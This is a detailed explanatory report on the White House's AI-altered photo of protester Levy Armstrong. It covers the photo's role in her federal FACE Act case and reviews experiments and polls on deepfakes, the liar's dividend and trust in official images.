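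Researchers could test this with the two photos. They could show some people only the original, and others the altered photo followed by either a written correction or the original. A week later, they could ask everyone how composed and how likeable Levy Armstrong seemed. If people who had seen both photos rated her the same as people who had seen only the original, showing the original would have undone the altered photo's effect. If they rated her as less composed while remembering that the tears were fake, O'Donnell would be right about this photo too.

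## How the photo entered the criminal case

Levy Armstrong was in custody on the day the White House posted her altered photo, and a criminal case against her had just begun. The law presumes her innocent, and some of the people who saw the picture could end up on her jury. The White House also mocked Congressman Jimmy Gomez by adding tears to his portrait, but he faced no jury and could respond from his own office.

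The White House, which published the altered photo, was also on the prosecution's side of the case. It and the Justice Department both belong to the executive branch, and the president supervises the Attorney General. A newspaper that doctored the same photo would have wronged Levy Armstrong, but it would not have been part of the government prosecuting her.

### The charges and the case so far

The case is United States v. Levy-Armstrong, number 26-CR-25 in the federal District of Minnesota. The Department of Justice's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* lists two charges: conspiracy against the right of religious freedom at a place of worship, and injuring, intimidating and interfering with people exercising that right. The department says about 40 "agitators" entered Cities Church in a "coordinated takeover-style attack", forced an end to the service and made congregants flee in fear.

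The second charge comes from the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act, which Congress passed in 1994 after violent protests at abortion clinics and which also protects places of worship. Prosecutors must prove force, a threat of force or physical obstruction. They allege that the protesters intimidated the congregation by occupying space and chanting, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The defendants argue that the allegations, even if true, would not amount to a crime under the Act. The Daily Signal's *Does the First Amendment Give You the Right to Disrupt a Church* noted that some churchgoers reported fearing that a mass shooting was under way.

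Accounts differ on how serious the charges are. *Journalist Georgia Fort, who filmed ICE protest in church, seeks dismissal* (Nesterak, 2026) describes a felony and a misdemeanour. The defendants' *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two* instead refers to two felonies with a combined maximum of 20 years in prison. The difference may arise because a first offence under the FACE Act carries up to a year in prison, but up to ten if someone is hurt.

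*United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a selective list of filings kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, dates the government's complaint against the first three defendants to 20 January, two days before the White House post. After the arrests, prosecutors called Levy Armstrong and Chauntyll Allen flight risks and asked the court to hold them or require $10,000 in cash bail, O'Neil reported in The Daily Signal. District Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that appeal on 23 January. A grand jury indicted nine people on 29 January, and a new indictment on 26 February raised the number to 39.

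In March the government dropped its charges against Heather Lewis, one of the 39 defendants. That month a magistrate judge called it "unacceptable" that prosecutors had given the defence no evidence, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul anti-ICE church protest*. Prosecutors later conceded that Georgia Fort, a journalist who had livestreamed the protest, did not join in the chanting, although the government had said in at least 15 search warrant applications that she did. In July a magistrate judge ordered the government to hand over grand jury transcripts, according to KFGO's *Judge orders federal government to hand over grand jury transcripts* (2026). NACDL's list shows that the transcripts were for the court's private review.

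All 38 remaining defendants have pleaded not guilty. In November the court held hearings on more than 60 motions, including many to dismiss the charges. At the start of December, NACDL's list showed no ruling on the motions to dismiss, although its latest entry was from 16 October.

### Kushner's request in February

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, brought the altered photo into the case at the start of February. In a four-page filing, he asked the court to lift its restrictions on her release. She needed permission to travel to other states or abroad, and she could not have a gun in her home. Kushner argued that the gun restriction also deprived her husband of his Second Amendment rights.

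Kushner mainly argued that Levy Armstrong was being treated unequally. The court had released several co-defendants on 30 January without the same restrictions, and he saw "no rational basis" for the difference. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes his reasons, including that she had lived in Minnesota for 23 years, had a husband and children there, ran two businesses and had no substantive criminal record.

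Kushner cited the photo as a possible reason the court had been easier on Levy Armstrong's co-defendants. He wrote that events in the week after her release might have "informed the Court of the government's bad faith". He said the altered photo darkened her face and made her "falsely appear that she was crying". He also mentioned that Attorney General Pam Bondi had posted the names and mugshots of 16 other protesters, according to The New Republic's *White House's AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. He closed by asking the court to weigh "the government's nakedly obvious bad faith" along with her background and her co-defendants' terms.

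According to The New Republic, Kushner claimed that the effect on the court had already happened. But the passage Raw Story quotes begins with "It is possible", so he was guessing at the judges' thinking. The photo also loosely fits his theory, because the White House posted it the day before Levy Armstrong left jail, not in the week afterwards. But the judge who set her conditions may not have known about it.

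NACDL's list includes neither Kushner's request nor an answer to it. The closest ruling it lists concerns William Kelly, whom agents arrested the same day as Levy Armstrong. On 23 March the court granted part of his request for easier release terms, and on 6 April it overruled the government's appeal. These rulings show the court was willing to relax such conditions, but they are no evidence that the photo influenced anyone. A judge could also have granted Kushner's request solely because of unequal treatment.

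### The photo in later motions

Fort's lawyers mentioned the alteration in *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (Walker, Ebert and colleagues, 2026), which they filed on 6 August. In a footnote, they wrote that the government had "staged and filmed arrests of certain defendants" and distributed the footage, altering it in Levy Armstrong's case. They contrasted this with the government's decision to prosecute Fort for publishing her own footage of the protest.

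The photo is a minor part of the motion, which rests mainly on officials' statements about Fort, the false claims that she chanted, and the refusal of several judges to approve charges against her before prosecutors went to a grand jury. Fort's lawyers had good reason to emphasise the false claims, because an agent swore to them and judges were asked to rely on them. The altered photo appeared on social media, and the lawyers do not accuse the government of presenting it in court.

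Don Lemon, the former CNN anchor, had also filmed inside the church. *Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (Thompson, Lowell and colleagues, 2026), filed a day after Fort's, cites a White House post that showed Lemon's picture after his arrest with the words "When life gives you lemons…", but it doesn't mention the altered photo. His lawyers called the post part of a "humiliation ritual" and argued that posts from the White House account help show that the aim was punishment. Levy Armstrong could make the same argument about her picture.

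On 31 August, defendants filed two joint motions to dismiss the case, one for vindictive and selective prosecution and the other for outrageous government misconduct. Either could plausibly cite the photo, but NACDL's list gives only their titles. The government opposed both in October.

Levy Armstrong's filing of 10 November concerns what she said in the church. The indictment quotes her as saying "the time for judgment has come", which prosecutors treat as a threat. Burris reported in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that the pastor, Jonathan Parnell, had told the grand jury he remembered her saying "judgment begins in the House of God", which he recognised as a quotation from the Bible. This misquotation is probably more useful to her defence than the altered photo, because it bears directly on whether she threatened anyone.

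### Prejudice to a future jury

On the day of the arrest, two experienced defence lawyers gave The Intercept different views of how the photo could matter in court. Jeffrey Lichtman said it could prejudice the case because it made Levy Armstrong "look weak and scared", which some people might interpret as guilt. He would also try to use it as evidence of a political prosecution, since he believed that the White House controlled Bondi and that she was responsible for the arrest.

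Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, said he would work hard to stop the White House from doing it again, but expected no dismissal "or any meaningful sanction from a judge". He was more outraged that the government had turned "a simple disorderly conduct case" into a federal prosecution. In June, St. Paul's city attorney, Irene Kao, announced that the protesters would not face state charges, according to Biblical Recorder's *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (2026). Her decision gives his complaint some support. Lawfare also judged that the protest may have broken local or state trespass law but that the federal charges looked like "overreach at best".

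Lichtman and Kuby could both be right, because a picture can influence some potential jurors without giving a judge enough reason to punish the government. Judges rarely dismiss charges over publicity alone, because courts have other ways to deal with it. Lawyers can ask potential jurors what they have seen, and the judge can exclude those who can't set it aside, instruct the rest to rely only on the evidence, or move the trial.

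It is also hard to predict which side the photo would hurt. Some jurors might take tears as a sign of guilt, as Lichtman feared, while others might pity a crying woman. Jurors who learned that the White House had added the tears might become suspicious of the prosecution. Experiments on fakes suggest that a false impression can outlast a correction, but none measured verdicts in a real trial.

The caption may be more prejudicial than the tears, because it presented the accusation as a fact. The same caption over Noem's original photo would have caused much the same problem.

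Professional rules restrict what prosecutors can say about a pending case. In *Experts*, an article for the Minnesota Reformer, Martucci quoted the American Bar Association's warning against comments with "a substantial likelihood of heightening public condemnation of the accused". Pete Johnson, a former prosecutor, told Martucci that defence lawyers can use such comments to challenge the charges, and that trying to tarnish someone in the media before a court has heard the case raises serious ethical issues.

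But these rules cover prosecutors and the people who assist them. The communications staff running the White House account don't clearly belong to either group, and many of them may not be lawyers. The rules apply more clearly to Bondi, who led the department bringing the case. Even a proven violation might only lead to a lawyer being disciplined, without helping Levy Armstrong.

### Vindictive prosecution

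The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from prosecuting someone as punishment for using a legal right, such as free speech. In the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota's federal courts, the defendant must prove with objective evidence that the prosecutor intended such punishment. Judges normally presume that officials have acted properly.

Lemon's lawyers also acknowledged that claims of this kind typically arise when prosecutors add charges after a defendant has exercised a right, and that few defendants in the circuit have successfully challenged their first indictment. But they argued that this case is unprecedented, and that judges in Minnesota have repeatedly found reasons to stop presuming that this administration acts properly.

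The altered photo is weak evidence of why prosecutors charged Levy Armstrong. It appeared after the complaint, so it can't have prompted the original charges, and no official has said that a prosecutor saw or approved it. Lemon's lawyers cited a 1987 decision from another circuit to argue that courts look at the conduct of the government as a whole, which would help connect the White House's posts to the prosecution. But officials can cruelly mock a defendant and still sincerely believe that she broke the law.

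An exchange on the day of the protest is better evidence of a connection. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, posted that President Trump would "not tolerate the intimidation and harassment of Christians" in their places of worship. Six minutes later Harmeet Dhillon, then head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, replied "ON IT!" Lemon's lawyers read this as the president giving an order and Dhillon accepting it. She may only have been announcing work her division would have done anyway. Either way, the exchange came before the charges and involved an official who helped bring them.

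Results in other cases have been mixed. A federal court refused to dismiss, on grounds of vindictive prosecution, the charges against Representative LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat (decision published by FindLaw). In November 2026, however, a judge took account of Trump's "animus" towards the voting machine company Smartmatic and ordered the Justice Department to show how its case against the company came about (Naham, 2026, *Judge issues major order forcing DOJ to show her how Smartmatic case*).

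Levy Armstrong is more likely to get an order to disclose internal records than a dismissal on this ground. To get such an order, a defendant needs specific facts that raise "significant doubt" about the government's motive. The photo could help raise that doubt, along with the officials' statements. It would help less with a claim of selective prosecution, which requires showing that the government did not prosecute similar people for similar conduct.

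The court might never have to decide what the photo shows about motive. In October a New Jersey judge dismissed the government's civil FACE Act lawsuit against pro-Palestinian protesters because the complaint didn't adequately describe a violation. Singh (2026), in *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*, reported that the government could file an amended version. If Provinzino accepts the Minnesota defendants' similar argument, she could dismiss the charges without considering why officials brought them.

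### Defamation

Kushner called the altered photo "outrageous defamation" in comments to the Associated Press that the San Mateo Daily Journal published. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a defamation claim would require a separate civil lawsuit.

Parts of a defamation claim look promising. Levy Armstrong wasn't crying, and a realistic picture can convey a false fact as well as a sentence can. As a well-known activist, she would probably have to prove that the White House knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. That is usually very difficult, but whoever ordered the tears knew they were fake. The White House would presumably reply that the picture was a joke and that crying during an arrest is not shameful. Her lawyers would have to persuade a court that looking frightened and broken damages the reputation of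 someone known for confronting the authorities.

The main obstacle is the government's immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs committed by its employees, but it excludes libel and slander. Suing the staff personally may not avoid this, because if the Attorney General certifies that they were acting within the scope of their jobs, the United States normally replaces them as the defendant and the exclusion defeats the claim. Levy Armstrong could contest the certification by arguing that faking a picture was not part of their jobs. That would be difficult, because White House communications staff are employed to post images.

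### Evidence of harm in the filings

Kushner's request and Fort's footnote are good evidence that defence lawyers found the altered photo useful, but much weaker evidence that it damaged Levy Armstrong's case. The court imposed the restrictions Kushner wanted removed, and he doesn't link them to the photo in the passages that Raw Story and The New Republic quoted. The photo didn't keep her in jail either, since Provinzino allowed her release the day after the White House posted it.

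Harm to her reputation is plausible, but those passages don't document any. Kushner mentioned her two businesses to explain why she needed to travel, and didn't describe any lost clients or cancelled work. Humiliation is a real injury even without financial loss, but it isn't by itself a reason to dismiss criminal charges.

As Kuby predicted, no sanction over the photo is known so far, although the court may not yet have ruled on the motions most likely to raise the issue. If the case reaches trial, questionnaires could show how many prospective jurors remember the picture, whether they know it was altered and what they think of the defendant. Messages between the White House and the Justice Department would reveal more about motive. If they showed that someone working on the prosecution had requested or approved adding the tears, the arguments about professional ethics and vindictive prosecution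 would be much stronger.

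## Experiments and surveys on trust in genuine images and in government

Several of the experts worried about harm well beyond Levy Armstrong and her case. They expected people who learned about the altered photo to become less willing to believe genuine official images, such as the military's clips of strikes on drug boats, and to trust the government less. Nobody seems to have tested this with the altered photo, but researchers have tested parts of the prediction, and pollsters have asked Americans about federal information and the president's AI pictures.

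### Three possible reactions

Someone who hears that the White House doctored a photo might look at pictures more carefully. If they then reject more fakes but still accept genuine photos, their discernment has improved. They might instead become cynical and doubt all pictures, whoever publishes them. Or they might distrust only the White House, doubting even its genuine photos but believing news photographers as much as before.

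In all three cases, people would be less likely to believe the White House's next fake. To tell the reactions apart, researchers also have to show people genuine photos from the White House and from at least one other source.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a paper mainly about AI-image detectors, includes a test in which people's discernment improved. At first, participants took 78% of the real photos and 58% of the AI-generated images for real, a gap of 20 percentage points. After seeing some examples, they became more suspicious of the fakes but not of the real photos. They then took 82% of the real photos and 44% of the fakes for real, which widened the gap to 38 points.

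People who read about the altered photo learn who posted a fake, but they get little practice in recognising the next one, especially since this one was hard to spot without the original. They therefore seem more likely to end up distrusting the White House, or pictures in general, than to get better at telling real from fake.

### How an exposed fake can help a liar

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the idea that calling genuine evidence fake works better when people know that fakes are common.

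Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, helps explain why. Suppose federal agents release a photo of a man at the scene of a crime, and he says that someone altered it. Guilty people say this about genuine photos too, but assume that a denial is ten times likelier when the photo really is false. The rule is then:

odds of alteration after the denial = odds before the denial × 10

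The numbers in this example are invented. A viewer who thinks the government alters 1 official photo in 1,000 starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the photo is altered. The denial raises those odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%, so this viewer should still be almost certain that the photo is genuine. Another viewer has heard about some doctored pictures and thinks the government alters 1 in 50. This viewer starts with odds of 1 to 49, and the denial raises them to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

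If the man is lying, the extra 16 percentage points of doubt help him even though he offered no evidence. An honest person benefits in the same way. When Kushner said that Levy Armstrong had not cried, people who already suspected the White House of doctoring pictures had more reason to believe him.

The example assumes the jump from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The White House publishes many pictures, so one exposed fake would justify that jump only if the viewer concluded that staff had probably altered others without anyone noticing. That conclusion isn't absurd, since outsiders caught this edit only because Noem had posted the original.

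The dividend can also shrink as more guilty people learn that denials work. They will deny genuine photos more often, which makes a denial weaker evidence that a photo is false. If a denial were only twice as likely for a false photo as for a genuine one, the more suspicious viewer would put the chance that the photo is false at about 4% instead of 17%. People falsely accused on the basis of a doctored photo would then find it harder to convince anyone.

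### Deepfakes, uncertainty and false denials

Much of the research on these indirect effects goes back to an experiment that Vaccari and Chadwick published in 2020. They showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some saw a 4- or 26-second excerpt, while others saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is voicing Obama.

Only about 16% of participants thought Obama had ever said the insult, and the excerpts fooled no more people than the full video. But more people were unsure after watching one of the two excerpts (35% and 37%) than after watching the full video (27.5%). People who were unsure then reported less trust in news on social media. The excerpts had no direct effect on this trust, and their indirect effect through uncertainty was very small.

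This experiment is often cited as evidence that deepfakes damage trust, but it also gives some reason for optimism about exposing them, because people who learned how the fake worked were less confused than those who saw it without an explanation. Everyone in the experiment watched some version of the deepfake, so it can't show whether people who see an exposed fake are more or less trusting than people who see no fake at all. The person who admitted to the fake was also a comedian giving a public warning, and viewers may be less forgiving of a government caught by journalists.

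In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain by calling a true story fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real politicians making an embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear.

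When people had only read about the remark, these false claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. Even people from the opposing party became a little less hostile. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two false claims.

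The dividend mostly did not appear when people had watched the remark on video. Only one of the four tests with video showed a gain in support, and that was for the version that blamed opponents. In 2021 and 2022, a recording apparently still protected well against a politician who lied about it.

The false claims didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence either, although Schiff and colleagues had expected them to. The researchers suggest that trust may have been too low to fall much, since 23% to 33% of people who saw no false claim said they trusted the media. People who read a false claim trusted the media 0.12 standard deviations less than people who read an apology, possibly because the apology raised trust by confirming that the journalists had been right.

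In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) doubted that video still offers so much protection. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words in a speech. The participants then read an invented statement in which the legislator either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake.

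On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the two legislators' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, while people who read an apology rated both at about 3.0. The claim also made people more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

Most of this large apparent dividend may reflect the harm done by apologising, because an apology for being drunk at work confirms that the legislator was drunk. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the advantage came through the belief that the video was fake, and they had no comparison group in which the legislator stayed silent. Their result therefore contradicts the earlier failures to find a dividend with video less directly than it seems to.

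A less prominent result is more relevant to genuine official footage. One of the legislators was Dade Phelan, then Speaker of the Texas House of Representatives. People who watched his real clip and read the apology, in which he accepted the video as genuine, were on average undecided about whether it was manipulated (4.1, where 4 meant "undecided"). Slurred speech can make real footage seem slowed down, so people might be less suspicious of other clips.

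As in the American experiments, calling the video fake had no direct effect on trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media somewhat less, but this may be because people who already distrust the media are quicker to judge a video fake.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media broadly than to change how people feel about one candidate. The experiments described here only partly support this. They found more uncertainty about particular videos and gains for politicians who lied, but little or no direct loss of trust in the media. But they all measured the effect of a single exposure, and years of fakes could have a larger effect.

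### Genuine photos that people take for AI

The clearest sign of general cynicism would be people rejecting ordinary news photos. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this in an experiment with 2,870 British adults. Everyone saw the same news article, with either a photo from a news agency or a similar AI-generated image. Some of the photos had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label.

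Many participants who saw the real photo thought it was AI-generated. People who believed a photo was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or rate the outlet highly, even when the photo was authentic. Labels on the AI images did little to correct mistakes about a picture's origin.

A newspaper can therefore lose readers' respect when they mistake a genuine photo for a fake. But the researchers controlled only which picture participants saw, and some may have thought the photo was fake because they already had a low opinion of the outlet. The experiment also took place before the White House altered Levy Armstrong's photo, so that alteration can't have caused the participants' suspicion.

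Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) describes the same kind of doubt in the comments under a Facebook post. Most commenters believed the photo was real, but others were unsure and asked for its source. One found it "so hard to tell" now that people can change anything in a picture. Asking for a source is sensible, and a thread in which most people accept a photo isn't a sign that trust has collapsed.

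In an experiment with 1,171 people, reported in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) found that AI-generated images reduced trust in a news organisation compared with real photos, however the organisation disclosed them. People were more forgiving when it said it used the images to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer.

This supports the idea that people hold a source responsible for its pictures and care about its reasons. The only reason the White House gave for adding tears was that the picture was a meme, which is very different from protecting a victim. Still, readers probably expect different things from a newspaper and from a partisan White House, so the loss of trust could be larger or smaller.

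### When the government is the source

The closest test with a government as the source comes from Canada. In July 2024, the Canadian Digital Service (2025) invited 3% of visitors to Canada.ca, the federal government's website, to take part in a study, and 1,513 Canadians did. They saw a stock photo of a woman in a feature about direct deposits and a decorative picture of three people with buildings for heads. Neither picture was AI-generated, but the researchers didn't tell participants that.

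Participants compared a government picture that carried an AI credit with the same picture without one. Only 22% trusted the credited version more, 40% trusted both equally, and the remaining 38% presumably trusted the uncredited version more. Most people therefore either didn't mind the credit or liked the openness.

One participant preferred the uncredited picture because "there's no way of knowing it was generated by AI". If an honest label similarly reduces trust in a government, officials who care only about the first impression will leave it off. If other publishers do label their AI images, viewers may also start to assume that anything without a label is genuine, which would make an unlabelled fake even easier to believe. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan refer to this possibility in the title of their paper, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*

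The Canadian team concluded that using AI can damage trust. But it asked people which picture they trusted more, which can't show whether their trust in the government fell. Visitors to a page about direct deposits also don't need its decorative pictures to be evidence of anything. A picture of an arrest is presented as fact about a real person, so concealing a change to it should matter much more.

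Other research suggests that governments don't lose trust simply by using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people trusted the government more when they read that AI was bringing concrete benefits in routine tasks than when they read about management by humans alone. They trusted it less when the description drew attention to the tensions in handing work to AI. The tasks didn't involve pictures, but the results are a reason to think that people would react more to the White House's deception than to the software it used.

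Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about political outreach. Participants thought that outreach would harm trust in the organisation more if AI rather than people did it and, separately, if it was meant to persuade rather than inform. The White House's post had both features if staff made the picture with AI. But participants were judging a practice the researchers described, and they might have reacted less strongly to a single post in a busy feed.

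A writer on the Singaporean commentary site Fulcrum argued that sloppy AI visuals from public agencies in Singapore and Malaysia reflect poorly on those agencies and could erode the government's credibility. The writer proposed better quality control, but that would not have helped with the altered Armstrong photo, which was objectionable because it was good enough to pass for real.

*False failures, real distrust* (Ahmed, Masood and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfakes about failures of public infrastructure. Exposure increased distrust in government among American participants but not among Singaporeans, and people with more education were less affected. Anyone who believed the deepfakes had a reason to think less of the government. The experts, by contrast, predict a loss of trust among people who find out that a picture is false and blame the government for making it.

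One experiment could test both Farid's prediction and the press photographers' fear for photography in general. Researchers could tell a random half of participants about the altered photo, then show everyone a mix of genuine and doctored pictures, some credited to the White House and some to a news agency. They could also ask how much participants trust the government.

### Trust in federal information before and after January 2026

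Without such an experiment, opinion polls can give only indirect evidence of the photo's effect. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) compares trust in information from the federal government in 2024 and 2026. Its latest survey included 1,036 adults and ran from 29 July to 10 August, about six months after the White House post.

| Information from the federal government about | High trust, 2024 | High trust, 2026 |
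|---|---|---|
| **Inflation and the cost of living** | 26% | 18% |
| **Health care** | 26% | 16% |
| **Jobs and unemployment** | 25% | 15% |
| **Elections and politics** | 22% | 13% |
| **The environment** | 21% | 12% |
| **Abortion** | 21% | 11% |

"High trust" here means a great deal or quite a bit of trust. The declines are what Spikes and Farid would have expected, but they are poor evidence that the altered photo reduced trust. The country changed presidents between the two surveys, and many people trust a government more when their own party runs it. Trust also fell by similar amounts on every topic, including jobs and the environment, which have no obvious connection to a doctored arrest photo. A broad loss of confidence in the administration would explain that pattern better.

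Trust in government information was already low shortly before the arrest. In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 American adults by the communications firm Proof Strategies, 31% said they trusted information from the US government, while 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*. These figures can't be used as a baseline for AP-NORC's 2026 results because the surveys asked different questions.

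Even good surveys taken the day before the post and a week after it would have been hard to interpret, because Alex Pretti died between those dates and people were still arguing about Renee Good's death. In a national Marquette Law School poll (2026), conducted mostly before Pretti's death, 62% said the shooting of Good was not justified. If people thought officials had misled them about a killing, that was a much stronger reason to lose trust than a picture with false tears.

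The effect of one post would also be too small for most polls to detect. If 36% of Americans learned about the altered photo and a tenth of them stopped trusting federal information because of it, national trust would fall by 3.6 percentage points. That would be a serious loss from one picture, but it is smaller than AP-NORC's 4.1-point margin of error.

Weekly polls show no sudden drop in presidential approval. YouGov (2026) put Trump's net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, at −18 between 23 and 26 January, up slightly from −20 the week before. Two weeks later it was −19, according to YouGov (2026), which also found approval of his handling of immigration at a record low. In *Confidence in Trump dips, and fewer now say they support his policies*, Hartig and Kiley (2026) reported his approval at 37% in January, down from 40% in the fall, so opinion was already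 slipping. These polls suggest that the post was not a political disaster, but they don't measure whether people believe official photos. Someone can approve of a president's policies while doubting his pictures.

There are signs of wider disbelief in real events. In May 2026, a poll by YouGov and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that 30% of Americans thought at least one of the attempts on Trump's life had been staged, according to Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure if attempts on Trump's* (2026). Exposure to fakes could partly explain this, but people staged and suspected hoaxes long before AI, and the poll has no earlier figure for comparison.

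Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, was more cautious in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). He thought the public was already losing confidence in elite institutions as judges of what is true, and that "AI exacerbates that trend". The polls are compatible with his view, but they can't show how much of the loss of confidence is due to AI.

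### Opinion of AI pictures by party

Polls are better at showing what people think of the practice itself. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 Americans three of the AI videos that Trump had posted: the fighter-jet video, the video of Obama's arrest and one of an imagined Gaza with a golden statue of Trump.

One question in YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) fits the altered photo much more closely. Between 2 and 5 February 2026, less than two weeks after the photo appeared, the survey asked 1,127 people whether it is acceptable for a US president to post "content about real events that has been altered by AI".

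| Share who disapproved or called it unacceptable | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighter-jet video** | 70% | 96% | 72% | 43% | 42% |
| **Obama arrest video** | 69% | 95% | 73% | 38% | 48% |
| **Gaza video** | 66% | 93% | 71% | 35% | 45% |
| **AI-altered content about real events** | 74% | 91% | 77% | 57% | 19% |

Democrats objected to everything. Republicans were divided over the three videos, and the word they chose most often for the fighter-jet video was "funny", but most of them rejected AI-altered content about real events. The public was at least as likely to call such content unacceptable as any of the other 39 actions in the February survey, including refusing to obey the Supreme Court and withholding disaster aid for political reasons.

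The result counts against the White House's defence that its picture was just another meme, because many people who enjoy the memes seem to dislike altered records of real events. However, the wording may explain some of the difference. The February question was about presidents in general, so Republicans could condemn the practice without criticising Trump. Respondents did not have to say whether the photo of Levy Armstrong was an example, and a supporter who took it as a joke might have answered differently if asked about it specifically.

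Trump's supporters can also reject an image they know he posted. In spring 2026, he posted an AI-generated image of himself as Jesus and deleted it after a backlash. A Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll found that 87% of Americans and 79% of Republicans reacted negatively to it, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026).

Nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked the image, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but about seven in ten still approved of the president's performance. That was ten points lower than before, at a time when religious leaders were also criticising his immigration crackdown and the war in Iran. White evangelicals apparently treated the image as a mistake by a president they otherwise supported. Nobody mistook it for a photograph, so their reaction can't show how they would respond to learning that he had misled them.

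### How much trust was left to lose

Many Americans had little trust in the president for the altered photo to reduce. In August 2026, 52% told YouGov (2026) that Trump often lies and another 20% that he sometimes does. Someone who already assumes that the White House is dishonest can take the altered photo as confirmation and give pollsters the same answer as before.

Republicans had more trust to lose, but they also had more reason to excuse the picture as a joke or a minor excess. Even so, Pew Research Center (2026) found in April that Trump's standing had declined at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, and public confidence in his use of military force had fallen over the same period. The altered photo could have contributed a little to Republicans' doubts, although a war is a far more likely cause.

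Low trust makes a null result hard to interpret. If distrustful people didn't change their answers after hearing about the altered photo, it could mean that one fake does no harm, or that earlier conduct had already done the harm. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because American participants' trust in government still fell after they saw a deepfake. Trust held steady in Singapore, where it is usually much higher.

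Trust in the president is also different from trust in everything the federal government publishes. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a survey from the third week after the White House post, found that 57% of Americans rated the National Park Service trustworthy and 8% untrustworthy. The figures were 52% and 12% for NASA, and 30% and 21% for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so people were still judging the agencies separately. If they blame only the White House for its altered photo, NASA's pictures should stay credible, but if their suspicion spreads to the whole government, the agencies that people trust most have the most trust to lose.

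## Other altered official photos and what followed

Official sources released doctored pictures both before and after the altered photo of Levy Armstrong's arrest. The earlier cases show how newsrooms reacted once they knew about the editing, and the later ones help test whether the White House changed its behaviour and whether other officials copied it.

### Two disputes in Washington

In January 2013 Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, published a group photo of her party's women in the new Congress. Her office had digitally added four women who weren't there when it was taken, and had moved and altered some of the others, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA, White House Photographers Criticize Doctored Photo*. The copy on Pelosi's Flickr page did not mention the changes.

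Pelosi called the picture "an accurate historical record" of who the Democratic women in Congress were. It was accurate about the membership, but most people would assume that everyone in a group photo had posed together. Ron Sachs, president of the White House News Photographers Association, said the picture called into question "the integrity of photos released by the government". He also complained that politicians were using Flickr and other social media to get around independent photographers.

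Press photographers gave much the same warnings in 2026. The Pelosi photo had little visible effect on newsrooms. After the story broke, iMediaEthics found Pelosi's version on two local news sites in New Hampshire, with no note about the editing. Criticism of official pictures can change how people work. In 2011 the White House adopted a policy against staging photos for the press, after Barack Obama re-enacted the start of his speech on Osama bin Laden's death for photographers. No similar rule is known to have followed the Pelosi photo.

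In 2018, Jim Acosta, a CNN reporter, argued with Trump at a televised press conference, and an intern tried to take the microphone from him. Hours later the White House withdrew his press pass. Sarah Sanders, the press secretary, accused him of "inappropriate behavior" towards the intern and posted a video as proof, without mentioning any editing.

Mediaite's *White House News Photographers Rip Sarah Sanders Over Acosta Video* reported that the clip came from an editor at InfoWars, a website known for conspiracy theories. The clip had 10 frames per second, while the broadcast footage had nearly 30. The missing frames make a movement look jerkier and can make it look more forceful. Converting the footage into a format for sharing online could have removed them without any intention to deceive.

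The photographers' association said it was "appalled" and that "manipulating images is manipulating truth", but said only that Sanders "may have shared" a manipulated video. The White House stood by its accusation. Later that month, a federal judge ordered the White House to temporarily restore Acosta's pass because it had not given him due process. Newsrooms had no reason to change how they treated official handouts, since they had filmed the press conference themselves and didn't need Sanders's copy.

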